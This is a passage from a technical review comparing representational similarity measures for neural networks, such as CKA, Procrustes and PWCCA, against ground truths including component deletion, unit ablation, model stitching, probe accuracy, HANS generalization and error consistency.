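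The test is less precise when the models differ greatly in depth, because it counts a wider band of cells as lying near the diagonal. For models with 80 and 32 layers, the band covers 61% of the table. A significant result then supports a rough ordering of the layers but does not show that each layer has a specific counterpart.

The pattern also depends on the inputs. On random strings of characters, the models still had many neighbours in common, but the best-matching layers were no longer at similar relative depths. Early and late layers grouped strings by their last few characters, so they resembled each other across models, while the middle layers did not.

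Csordás and colleagues found a similar result with another method. They trained linear maps to predict each layer of a deep Qwen language model from each layer of a shallower one, and the predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth. They take this as evidence that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, but maps between activations cannot show whether the computations are the same.

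Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, found no clear order when they matched each layer separately in four Llama and Qwen models, whether they used RSA, linear prediction or a method that matches individual neurons. The order appeared only when they matched all layers at once and required every layer to carry an equal share of the match. Their texts differed from Wolfram and Schein's, and they averaged activations over all tokens, so the choice of measure may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

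Their control is a reason for caution about the matches they found. They tested each match by using one model's activations to reconstruct the other's on new texts. The reconstructions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.56 with the real activations, but randomly reassigning the layers lowered the correlations by only 0.01 to 0.05. Because the best assignment did so little better than a random one, a measure's failure to recover the order of layers across architectures is not good evidence against it.

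## Deleting components, ablating units and stitching networks

A measure that can match the same layer across seeds may still be insensitive to damage to that layer. To test this, an experimenter can remove part of the layer's representation, check how much information was lost, and compare the distance between the original and reduced representations with the distance between seeds.

### The deletion test on BERT

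Ding and colleagues ran this test on the last layer of a pretrained BERT base model. The layer has 768 neurons and so up to 768 principal components. They deleted more and more components, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe on the rest to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They also measured the distance between the intact layer and the reduced one. The threshold for detection was again the average distance between seeds.

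The probe was right 80% of the time on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The first two columns of numbers show when each measure crossed its threshold. The last two columns come from a larger benchmark built on the same idea.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point | Benchmark, Spearman | Benchmark, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.870 | 0.690 |
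| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.860 | 0.677 |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.751 | 0.564 |

CKA did not detect the damage until only about 23 components were left. By then, the probe had lost 17 of its 30 points above chance. Someone relying on CKA would have judged a badly damaged layer to be as close to the original as the same layer from another seed.

The thresholds differ between measures, so a measure could detect deletions late either because it barely responds to deletion or because it responds strongly to the seed. PWCCA responds so strongly to the seed that it failed the seed test on BERT, yet it detected the deletions first, so losing small components must change its value a great deal. CKA did well on the seed test, so it probably detected deletions late because it responds weakly to them.

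For the benchmark, Ding and colleagues took ten BERT models with different seeds and made 14 versions of each layer, with between 0 and 767 components deleted, giving 140 representations per layer. They scored the measures with their usual protocol, using probe accuracy as the function, and averaged the results over layers 8 to 12. They left out earlier layers because probes on them did little better than guessing.

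CKA can reach a correlation of 0.751 despite missing so much because a rank correlation ignores the size of a change. Within a single network, deleting more components always increases the CKA distance from the intact layer, even if only by a millionth, so the ranking is correct. But 126 of the 139 comparisons with the reference involve a network with another seed. In those comparisons, the effect of the seed can hide a small change, which probably explains most of CKA's deficit.

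PWCCA and Procrustes differ by only 0.01, and Ding and colleagues did not test the differences for significance here or in their layer-depth set. The result supports ranking both measures above CKA for this kind of damage, but not ranking either above the other.

### Why the measures react so differently

Ding and colleagues explain these results with a simplified case in which two representations have the same singular vectors. Their principal components then point in the same directions and arrange the inputs identically along each one, and only the sizes differ. A component's size is its singular value $\sigma_i$, the square root of its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. If the second representation has singular values $\tau_i$ and both are scaled to unit norm, then

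$$d_{\text{Proc}}^2=\sum_i(\sigma_i-\tau_i)^2,\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2\tau_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i^4}} .$$

Procrustes compares the singular values themselves, while CKA compares their squares and multiplies them together, so the largest values dominate it.

Deletion is a special case in which some $\tau_i$ are zero and the others keep their proportions. Call the set of deleted components $D$. The formulas then depend only on how much of the representation was in $D$:

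$$d_{\text{Proc}}^2=2-2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon},\quad \varepsilon=\frac{\sum_{i\in D}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2};\qquad 1-\text{CKA}=1-\sqrt{1-\delta},\quad \delta=\frac{\sum_{i\in D}\sigma_i^4}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of the variance deleted, and $\delta$ is the same share computed with each component's variance squared. For mean CCA, the distance is the fraction of components deleted, whatever their size.

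If a representation has singular values of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, deleting the four small components reduces it from five dimensions to one. Those components hold 4/104 of the variance, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.038 and the squared Procrustes distance is about 0.04. But $\delta$ is only 4/10,004, so the CKA distance is about 0.0002 and CKA rounds to 1.000. Mean CCA loses four of its five correlations, which gives a distance of 0.8.

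The figure of 0.8 comes from counting every deleted component as a correlation of zero. Ding and colleagues' formula does this when the intact layer comes first, because it averages over that layer's neurons. Many definitions of CCA average over the narrower layer instead, so only the surviving component counts and the distance is 0. Anyone running a deletion test on CCA therefore has to state which average they used.

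PWCCA, the version used in the BERT test, lies between mean CCA and the other two measures. If each neuron in the example carries one component, PWCCA's weights are proportional to the singular values. The deleted components then have 4/14 of the total weight, so the distance is about 0.29.

CCA has the opposite fault, because it ignores changes in a component's size unless the component disappears. If the second representation has singular values of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10, the first component has shrunk tenfold and the last has grown tenfold. The CKA distance is 0.98 and the squared Procrustes distance is 1.56, but every canonical correlation is still 1, so all the CCA measures give a distance of 0. These measures also jump when a component's size reaches zero. Shrinking the four small components to a millionth of their size leaves mean CCA unchanged, but deleting them changes it by 0.8. With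 real activations, the result may depend on the threshold below which the software treats a singular value as zero.

Procrustes avoids both extremes, which is consistent with its steady performance in the BERT tests. But its weighting by variance suits a task only if the information the task needs is spread across the components roughly as the variance is.

### Silencing units inside a network

The deletion test measured what a new classifier could still decode from the damaged layer, but it didn't run the rest of BERT on that layer to see how the network's output would change. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (Hayne, Jung and Carter, 2024) tested both effects. It ablated groups of units likely to carry information, then compared the similarity scores with the change in what a linear decoder could extract from the layer and the change in the network's own performance.

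All the measures tested were more sensitive to changes in decodability than to changes in performance. On average, Procrustes and CKA did better than CCA-based measures with regularization, which limits the influence of low-variance directions. This advantage was smaller when the target was network performance.

Similarity measures and linear decoders both work from a layer's activations. Harvey and colleagues proved that CKA and CCA each equal an average agreement between linear decoders. A network's performance also depends on the weights of later layers, which similarity measures don't use, so they cannot distinguish a unit that affects the output from one that doesn't.

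For example, a layer could have two independent units. The first has a singular value of 10, but its outgoing weights are zero. The second has a singular value of 1, and the output depends entirely on it.

| Silenced unit | Effect on the output | CKA distance | Squared Procrustes distance | Mean CCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, ignored by later layers | none | 0.99 | 1.80 | 0.5 |
| Small, used by later layers | becomes constant | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

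CKA and Procrustes scores change a lot under the ablation that leaves the network's output the same, and hardly at all under the one that stops the network from working. Mean CCA does not distinguish between the two ablations. However, if the measures are meant to track decodable information, their scores should change under both, because each ablation destroys a signal a decoder could have read.

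The example also suggests why Procrustes and CKA lose some of their advantage. Both give more weight to high-variance directions. This weighting helps if those directions contain most of the easily decodable information, but later layers can amplify a weak signal or discard a strong one.

Performance after ablation is an imperfect measure of what a network uses. If two units carry the same signal, silencing one may not change performance even though the network normally uses both. Silencing units can also give later layers activations unlike any they received in training, which alone may lower performance. Ablating groups of units together reduces the first problem but can make the second worse.

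### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching replaces part of one network with part of another. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general way of comparing representations. The early layers come from a "sender" network $A$ and the later layers from a "receiver" $B$, with a small trainable layer $s$ between them:

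$$F_s=B_{>\ell}\circ s\circ A_{\le\ell},\qquad \text{penalty}=\min_{s}\,\mathcal L(F_s)-\mathcal L(B).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the test error. The experimenter freezes both networks, trains only $s$ on the task, and compares the stitched network's error with the receiver's own. A penalty of 3 points means that replacing the receiver's first $\ell$ layers with the sender's lowers accuracy by at most 3 points. CKA has no such units, so it is hard to interpret the difference between scores of 0.9 and 0.8.

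The choice of stitching layer determines which differences between representations raise the stitching penalty. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a 1×1 convolution, which forms weighted sums of the sender's channels at each position in the image, with the same weights everywhere. It can therefore mix channels but cannot move information from one part of the image to another. Shuffling the positions in a layer would raise the stitching penalty because a 1×1 convolution cannot undo the shuffle, but CKA would stay the same because the shuffle is an orthogonal transformation.

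A stitching layer that is too powerful could solve the task by itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) states that the layer must be flexible enough for non-trivial alignments, but that the stitched network should have no more capacity than its two parts combined. Bansal and colleagues checked their stitching layers by using an untrained network as the sender, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. When they also retrained the receiver's layers, an untrained sender could do as well as a trained one, which made the comparison useless.

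In their main experiment, they stitched pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed. The architectures ranged from a small convolutional network to a 164-layer residual network and a vision transformer. In every architecture, the stitched networks had nearly the same error as the originals, whichever layer they were stitched at. This held even when the two networks had been trained on different images.

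CKA was less consistent. For networks that differed only in their seed, it varied between architectures and could be as low as 0. Bansal and colleagues also compared an ordinary supervised network with a self-supervised one, which first learns from images without labels. Across layers, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%.

They argue that CKA is too low in such cases because it counts features that no later layer needs. In their example, adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers CKA, although a stitching layer can discard them. If the original has 100 independent coordinates and all 1,100 have equal variance, CKA falls to $\sqrt{100/1100}$, or about 0.30, even with unlimited inputs.

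Unlike CKA, stitching also depends on which network supplies the early layers. Replacing the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of one trained on 25,000 could lower its error. Layers from wide networks likewise improved narrow ones, but not the reverse. Bansal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that more data and greater width produce better versions of the same representation.

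### What happens to CKA during stitching

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) used stitched networks to test similarity measures directly. They compared two ways of finding the stitching layer. Direct matching uses least squares to bring the sender's activations as close as possible to the receiver's. Task-loss matching trains the stitching layer so that the stitched network gives the right outputs.

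They stitched networks with different seeds from three convolutional architectures. On ResNet-20, task-loss matching nearly reproduced the receiver's accuracy. Its worst result was 80% of that accuracy, when stitching after the first layer. Direct matching worked well at many layers but failed completely at several others, even though it brought the activations as close to their targets as a linear map can. The least-squares error weights all deviations of the same size equally, but some may affect the receiver's output strongly and others hardly at all.

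In another experiment, they started from the least-squares solution and continued training on the task. As the stitched network's performance improved, the CKA between the transformed activations and the receiver's own activations fell. The fraction of variance explained by linear regression also fell, but unlike the drop in CKA, this was inevitable because training started from its maximum.

Csiszárik and colleagues then stitched a trained network to itself, using a stitching layer that at first changed nothing, and trained the layer to reduce CKA while keeping the network's accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, successful stitches between different ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92. Performance can therefore stay nearly unchanged when CKA is low, but this layer was trained specifically to lower CKA, so the result gives little evidence of how often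 ordinary training produces such cases.

High CKA does not guarantee compatibility either, at least without a stitching layer. Rotating a layer's activations leaves their CKA with the originals at 1, but most rotations would ruin the output because the later layers were trained on the original coordinates. A linear stitching layer can undo the rotation in a fully connected network. More generally, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the generalization error of stitched models in terms of kernel alignment, which CKA computes after centring. Strong alignment therefore limits the stitching error, but weak alignment does not imply a large error, as the experiment with the self-stitched network confirms.

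Csiszárik and colleagues limited the stitch to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. One version chose these dimensions by least squares, to preserve as much of the variance as possible, and the other learned them from the task. With the same number of dimensions, the learned version was more accurate. The size of a principal component is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the later layers depend on it. Ding and colleagues deleted the smallest components first in their deletion test, so they may have deleted some components that mattered more to the later layers than those they kept.

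### Networks that stitch despite using different features

Bansal and colleagues inferred from low stitching penalties that networks have nearly equivalent representations, but some later results were hard to reconcile with this. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues found that stitches worked even from late layers into much earlier ones. They suspected that the stitching layer was producing activations that differed from the receiving network's usual ones but led to similar outputs. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) argues that defining similarity purely by function has serious drawbacks.

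Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the inference with networks they had trained to use different features. They gave each digit in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its own background colour, such as red for every 0 and green for every 1. A network can classify these images by colour or by shape. To control which feature a network used, they trained one on images where only the digit predicted the label and another on images where only the colour did.

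They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which colour and digit agreed. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks were compatible, although one classified by colour and the other by shape.

The colour network had seen digits in training, so its activations might still have contained their shapes even though it had no use for them. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain coloured images without digits and stitched it into a network trained on greyscale digits. They also trained and tested the stitching layer on plain colours, so that no information about shape could pass through. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the stitched network reached 100% accuracy on colours at every layer.

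They got the same result without a sender network. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, added noise to each to make 6,000 examples per class, and fed these through a stitching layer into the digit network. The clustered noise was fully compatible with that network.

Clusters explain how this is possible. Suppose the sender's activations for the ten classes form tight clusters with linearly independent centres $c_1,\dots,c_{10}$. For any ten target vectors $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$, there is then a matrix $M$ with

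$$Mc_k=t_k\quad\text{for every }k .$$

If each $t_k$ is an activation that the receiver classifies as digit $k$, the stitched network gives the right answers whatever the clusters represent. Smith and colleagues supported this explanation by increasing the noise around the random vectors. As the clusters became harder to separate, the stitched network's accuracy fell.

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues deliberately mismatched the classes. They stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitching layer on shifted labels, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. Stitching still worked, especially at later layers. The network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart, yet the stitching layer made the rest of the network treat a 7 as an 8.

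The effect also occurs beyond digits. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks stitched just before three of the receiver's blocks and before its final classifier. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task.

| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into an ImageNet network | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
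| ImageNet network (10 classes) into a birdsong network | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Network trained on stylized images into an ImageNet network | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Late layers were the easiest to stitch, as one would expect if clustering matters, because trained classifiers separate their classes better in deeper layers. The stitch in the last row failed. Its sender had learned from images whose textures no longer revealed the class, and it was much less accurate on its own task than the ImageNet network was. Smith and colleagues believe this explains the failure, but they note that a stitch can also fail because training did not find a good map. They trained each of these stitching layers for only 20 epochs (passes through the data), without tuning.

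In the experiments with plain colours, noise and birdsong, the stitched network's task differed from the one the receiver had learned. Bansal and colleagues never claimed that stitching works as a test of similarity under those conditions. The first colour experiment is more damaging because it stays within their setting, where both networks can solve the same task. Their control with an untrained sender shows that the stitching layer cannot easily create class clusters, but it doesn't rule out this problem, because a trained sender already has those clusters, whichever features it uses.

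Smith and colleagues also question whether stitching can show that one representation is better than another. The colour network improved the digit network, but at some layers the digit network also improved the colour network, and they cannot each be better than the other. Accuracy even rose when they stitched a network to itself. The stitching layer evidently does some processing of its own, so a small improvement may not come from the sender.

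*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failure to standard stitching ignoring the two networks' invariances, and proposes a version that accounts for them. The colour network gives the same answer when the digit changes, and the digit network does so when the colour changes, but this difference doesn't show up on images where colour and digit always agree. To check for a suspected shortcut, an experimenter can test the stitched network on images where the two cues conflict. If it follows the colour while the receiver alone follows the digit, the low penalty came from shared labels rather than shared features.

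Stitching accuracy is therefore a risky ground truth for similarity measures. It can test whether a measure predicts that one network can use another's activations through a simple map. But a measure that correctly separated the colour network from the digit network would score worse on this test, because their stitching penalty is zero or below.

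## Predicting probe accuracy and accuracy on shifted data

Besides the deletion benchmark, Ding and colleagues tested similarity measures against two simpler ground truths than stitching. One is the accuracy of a probe on a layer. The other is the accuracy of the whole network on shifted data, meaning inputs that differ systematically from those it was trained on. They used the same protocol as before, which correlates each network's distance from a reference with its accuracy gap. These are results from 2021, and the Spearman correlations range from about 0.9 to almost zero:

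| Representations | Target | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 BERT base models, 12 layers each | QNLI probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Same | SST-2 probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| 5 ResNet-14 models, 14 layers each | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Same | SVHN probe | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| 100 BERT base models, varying fine-tuning seed | HANS accuracy | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
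| 100 BERT medium models, varying both seeds | Antonymy stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Same | Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| 100 ResNet-14 models, varying training seed | CIFAR-10C accuracy | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

The first four rows compare layers of different depths. The last four compare the same layer across networks, with correlations averaged over layers. PWCCA has no results for images because there were fewer images than neurons.

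### Layer depth and probe accuracy

The QNLI probe decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the SST-2 probe decides whether a sentence is positive or negative. CKA and Procrustes distance did about equally well on both. PWCCA did worse, as its failure in the seed test suggested. Plain mean CCA reached 0.849 and 0.857, so PWCCA's weighting seems to have lowered its scores here.

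Correlations near 0.9 are weaker evidence for the measures than they seem, because probe accuracy and the distance between representations both depend strongly on depth. A trivial measure that only counted the layers between two representations might also do well. Comparing the real measures with this baseline would show how much they add. One could also compute the correlation separately within each layer to hold depth constant.

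For images, the probes classified the 100 kinds of object in CIFAR-100 and the house numbers in SVHN. The correlations were much lower. CKA was slightly ahead on both tasks by Spearman's coefficient, but Procrustes was ahead by Kendall's (0.376 to 0.359 on CIFAR-100 and 0.272 to 0.255 on SVHN). With only five networks, differences this small don't justify preferring either measure.

### Networks that differ only on unfamiliar sentences

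The HANS benchmark uses networks from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples varied between runs.

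All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By this rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% (Ding and colleagues report 0% to nearly 60%). On pairs that only swapped subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

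All three similarity measures tracked these differences to some extent, even though Ding and colleagues computed the measures from activations on ordinary MNLI sentences, where the models had almost identical accuracy. The models' hidden layers differed on these sentences in ways that were related to how the models would handle sentences of another kind. Researchers might therefore be able to use a similarity measure to detect that two networks with similar accuracy will generalize differently, before collecting the data on which they differ.

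Predicting accuracy on shifted data this way would still require some knowledge of that data. The protocol used the model with the highest HANS accuracy as its reference, which can't be identified without running HANS. With only MNLI, a user could tell which models were unusual, but not which of them generalized well. A correlation of 0.55 also means that many models would be ranked in the wrong order.

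The measures may have correlated with accuracy just by separating two groups among the 100 models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group as using syntax and the other as treating a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. It cites a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are low-error regions of the space of possible weights. A measure that only distinguished the two groups would still correlate positively with accuracy. Correlations within each group would show whether it also detects smaller differences.

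The average over layers hides a large change in CKA's performance:

| BERT layer | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.361 | 0.405 |
| 7 | 0.647 | 0.658 | 0.647 |
| 9 | 0.589 | 0.419 | 0.641 |
| 12 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.574 |

CKA did as well as the other measures in the middle layers but much worse in the last layers. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA did significantly better than Procrustes, and Procrustes did significantly better than CKA, according to a bootstrap test. In earlier layers the differences were not always significant. CKA gives heavy weight to the largest principal components, which could explain its drop in the last layers if those components mostly encode the three MNLI answers, on which the models largely agree.

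PWCCA failed the seed test because it responded strongly to the seed. The result here also shows that part of that response followed a real difference in behaviour.

### The challenge sets

Ding and colleagues then built sets of models on which none of the measures did well, and offered them as a challenge for future work. For language, they combined ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds to get 100 versions of BERT medium, a smaller BERT with eight layers. They fine-tuned these on MNLI and tested them on two "stress tests", one involving antonyms and the other numbers. For images, they trained 100 residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10C, which has 19 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

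On the antonymy test, the correlations were weak but mostly positive, and PWCCA reached 0.346 at layer 6. On the numerical test, they were not significant at most layers. The exceptions included CKA, with correlations of 0.260 at layer 6 and 0.250 at layer 7, but even these results are doubtful because the p-values assume independence and the models share pretraining seeds. On the corrupted images, Procrustes's correlations ranged from −0.225 for altered contrast to 0.171 for one kind of noise. The paper's summary table lists CKA's average on CIFAR-10C as 0.041, but the appendix shows that this is Procrustes's Kendall coefficient and that CKA's Spearman correlation is 0.057.

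Ding and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. Accuracy varied less than on HANS, so there was less variation for a measure to predict. It may also be harder to account for differences in pretraining and fine-tuning at the same time. The comparison with HANS cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the target, the seeds and the model size all changed together.

An experimenter could use the 100 BERT medium models to separate the two explanations. One test is to hold the pretraining seed fixed, compute the correlation among the ten models that share it, and average over the ten seeds. If the correlation rose substantially, varying both seeds was probably the problem. The experimenter could also test the same 100 models on HANS. If their accuracies varied widely and the measures correlated with them, then the measures can work when both seeds vary, and the small range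 of accuracies on the stress tests becomes the more likely explanation. A third test is to select only those of the original 100 HANS models with similar accuracies and check whether the correlation of 0.55 disappears.

The image results show that the second explanation is incomplete, because the measures also failed on the image networks, which had no separate pretraining and fine-tuning stages. However, training from scratch may change many things in a network that are unrelated to its accuracy on corrupted images, and these changes could hide the relevant differences in a similar way.

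The correlation is also weak without distribution shift. Cui and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 ResNet-18 models and included accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The correlation there was only 0.163 for CKA and 0.167 for their corrected version, barely higher than on corrupted images.

The target itself may be noisy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an experiment in which a BERT base model was fine-tuned 1,000 times on MRPC, a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of test error between runs was 0.80 points. The estimated standard deviation with an unlimited test set was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from which examples happened to be in the test set. If measured accuracy is true accuracy plus independent error, the correlation between the two is about

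$$\frac{0.21}{0.80}\approx 0.26 .$$

A distance that tracked true accuracy perfectly would then correlate at only about 0.26 with measured accuracy. For BERT large, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all the variation was real. To check a stress test for this problem, one can split its examples into two random halves and correlate the models' accuracies on them. No similarity measure could be expected to do well if the models rank differently on the two halves, but if the rankings agree, the low correlations are due to the measures.

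### Later measures on the same benchmarks

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, proposed a distance designed to show how differently two layers would serve as inputs to ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. If $f_1(s)$ and $f_2(s)$ are the two layers' centred and scaled responses to input $s$, with covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the squared distance is

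$$d_\lambda^2=\mathbb E\Big[\big(f_1(s)^\top(\Sigma_1+\lambda I)^{-1}f_1(t)-f_2(s)^\top(\Sigma_2+\lambda I)^{-1}f_2(t)\big)^2\Big],$$

averaged over independent inputs $s$ and $t$. With $\lambda=0$, the inverse matrices remove differences in variance between directions, and for layers of equal width the result is equivalent to a CCA distance. With a large $\lambda$, the inverse matrices are nearly proportional to the identity, so the formula compares ordinary inner products, much as CKA does.

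Boix-Adserà and colleagues repeated three of the benchmarks. With a large $\lambda$, GULP followed probe accuracy across BERT layers better than any other measure, including CKA. On HANS, where they used 50 of the 100 models, a small $\lambda$ worked best, and GULP was among the leading measures, together with CCA, PWCCA and Procrustes. No measure had a large correlation on the stress tests. GULP can do well on either of the first two benchmarks, but with a different $\lambda$ for each, so someone who doesn't yet know which differences matter has no clear way to choose $\lambda$.

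In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) reported higher correlations on the stress tests with a version of CKA based on diffusion geometry. The correlation was 0.41 for antonymy and 0.20 for numbers, which is still weak. (Their table appears to swap the labels of the Spearman and Kendall coefficients.) Their measure combines several layers, while the earlier figures are averages over single layers. Plain CKA had already reached 0.260 on the numerical test at its best layer, so some of the improvement may come from using more informative layers.

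The advantage of Procrustes in 2021 was its consistency across benchmarks, but that consistency has not held in every later test. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* repeated the deletion benchmark on ResNet-18 models and found that, at one layer, Procrustes had a Kendall correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.66 for CKA and 0.84 for PWCCA.

### What accuracy and probes leave out

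A measure can also correlate poorly with accuracy because it detects real differences that accuracy doesn't reflect, since two equally accurate networks can fail on different inputs. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 models whose MNLI accuracies were all within 1.2 points of each other, but an average pair gave different answers to 6.9% of the examples. A measure that closely tracked these disagreements could do badly on a benchmark based on accuracy gaps.

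HANS accuracy has the same weakness, because the category used in the benchmark combines five sentence types. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, and from 12 to 72% on sentences with conjunctions. Two models with the same overall accuracy could therefore succeed on different types.

Accuracy on this category also depends on how readily a model predicts an implication, not just on its syntactic knowledge. The correct answer is always that the first sentence does not imply the second, so a model that always predicted an implication would score 0%. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, higher than most of the trained models, despite having less knowledge of language. The similarity measures may therefore have partly tracked the tendency to predict an implication. Including pairs where the implication does hold would help to separate this tendency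 from the ability to tell the two cases apart.

Probe accuracy has a different limitation, because a linear probe with two possible answers uses only one weighted sum of a layer's neurons. The QNLI and SST-2 probes together therefore use only two directions in BERT's 768-dimensional activation space.

GULP aims to cover every possible regression target, which avoids choosing a handful of probes, but it does not cover every kind of readout. Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared 37 image classifiers by fitting ridge regressions to random labels. When GULP's $\lambda$ matched the regression's penalty, GULP tracked the differences between the regressions' predictions better than CKA, CCA or PWCCA. When they replaced ridge regression with logistic regression, a common choice for classification probes, GULP was no better than the other measures. A measure that predicts how one type of probe behaves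 therefore needs a separate test for another type, even when both probes are linear and read the same layer.

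## Using prediction agreement and error consistency as the target

A ground truth built from individual predictions can separate equally accurate networks that fail on different inputs. The simplest is the disagreement rate, the share of $n$ test inputs on which two networks choose different classes:

$$\text{disagreement}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i\neq\hat y'_i\big].$$

This rate still depends on accuracy. When only one of two networks is right, their answers differ, so networks with accuracies of 95% and 70% must disagree on at least 25% of inputs. A similarity measure that tracked only accuracy would therefore predict disagreement to some extent.

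The Jensen-Shannon divergence uses the class probabilities instead of the chosen class. If the two networks give an input the probabilities $p$ and $q$, and $m=(p+q)/2$, then

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{m_y}+\tfrac12\sum_y q_y\log\frac{q_y}{m_y},$$

and the target is its average over all inputs. With natural logarithms it ranges from 0 to 0.69. The probabilities (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) lead to different predictions, but their divergence is only 0.0002. The probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) lead to the same prediction, and their divergence is 0.19. The two targets can therefore put pairs of networks in opposite orders.

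### Correcting for chance agreement

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to find out whether two classifiers fail on the same inputs more often than their accuracies would produce by chance. They record only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of inputs on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong. Two independent classifiers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ would be expected to reach

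$$c_{\text{exp}}=ab+(1-a)(1-b),$$

and error consistency is the excess agreement as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa computed on whether each classifier gets each input right. A value of 0 means that the classifiers agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same inputs.

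If both accuracies are 95%, chance agreement is $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$. An observed agreement of 93% sounds high, but it gives

$$\kappa=\frac{0.93-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx 0.26 .$$

These classifiers are both wrong on 1.5% of inputs, six times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. But 70% of each classifier's errors are on inputs the other gets right.

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers with people on unusual images, such as line drawings, silhouettes, and objects covered in the texture of another object. On the textured images, the average $\kappa$ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard classifier. Networks were much more consistent with each other. The highest score, 0.793, was between an 18-layer and a 121-layer network from different families. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks used similar strategies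 to each other but different ones from people.

### How unequal accuracies limit the score

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, emphasize that $\kappa$ cannot be high when the two accuracies are far apart. Agreement is highest when the better classifier fails only on inputs that the weaker one also gets wrong. They then differ on a share $|a-b|$ of the inputs, so

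$$\kappa_{\max}=\frac{1-|a-b|-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two networks have accuracies of 95% and 70%, their agreement is at most 0.75 and chance agreement is 0.68, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed $0.07/0.32\approx 0.22$. The minimum $\kappa$ is calculated the same way, by assuming that their errors overlap as little as possible.

| Accuracies | Chance agreement | Lowest κ | Highest κ |
|---|---|---|---|
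| 95% and 95% | 0.905 | −0.05 | 1 |
| 95% and 90% | 0.860 | −0.07 | 0.64 |
| 95% and 70% | 0.680 | −0.09 | 0.22 |
| 75% and 70% | 0.600 | −0.38 | 0.88 |
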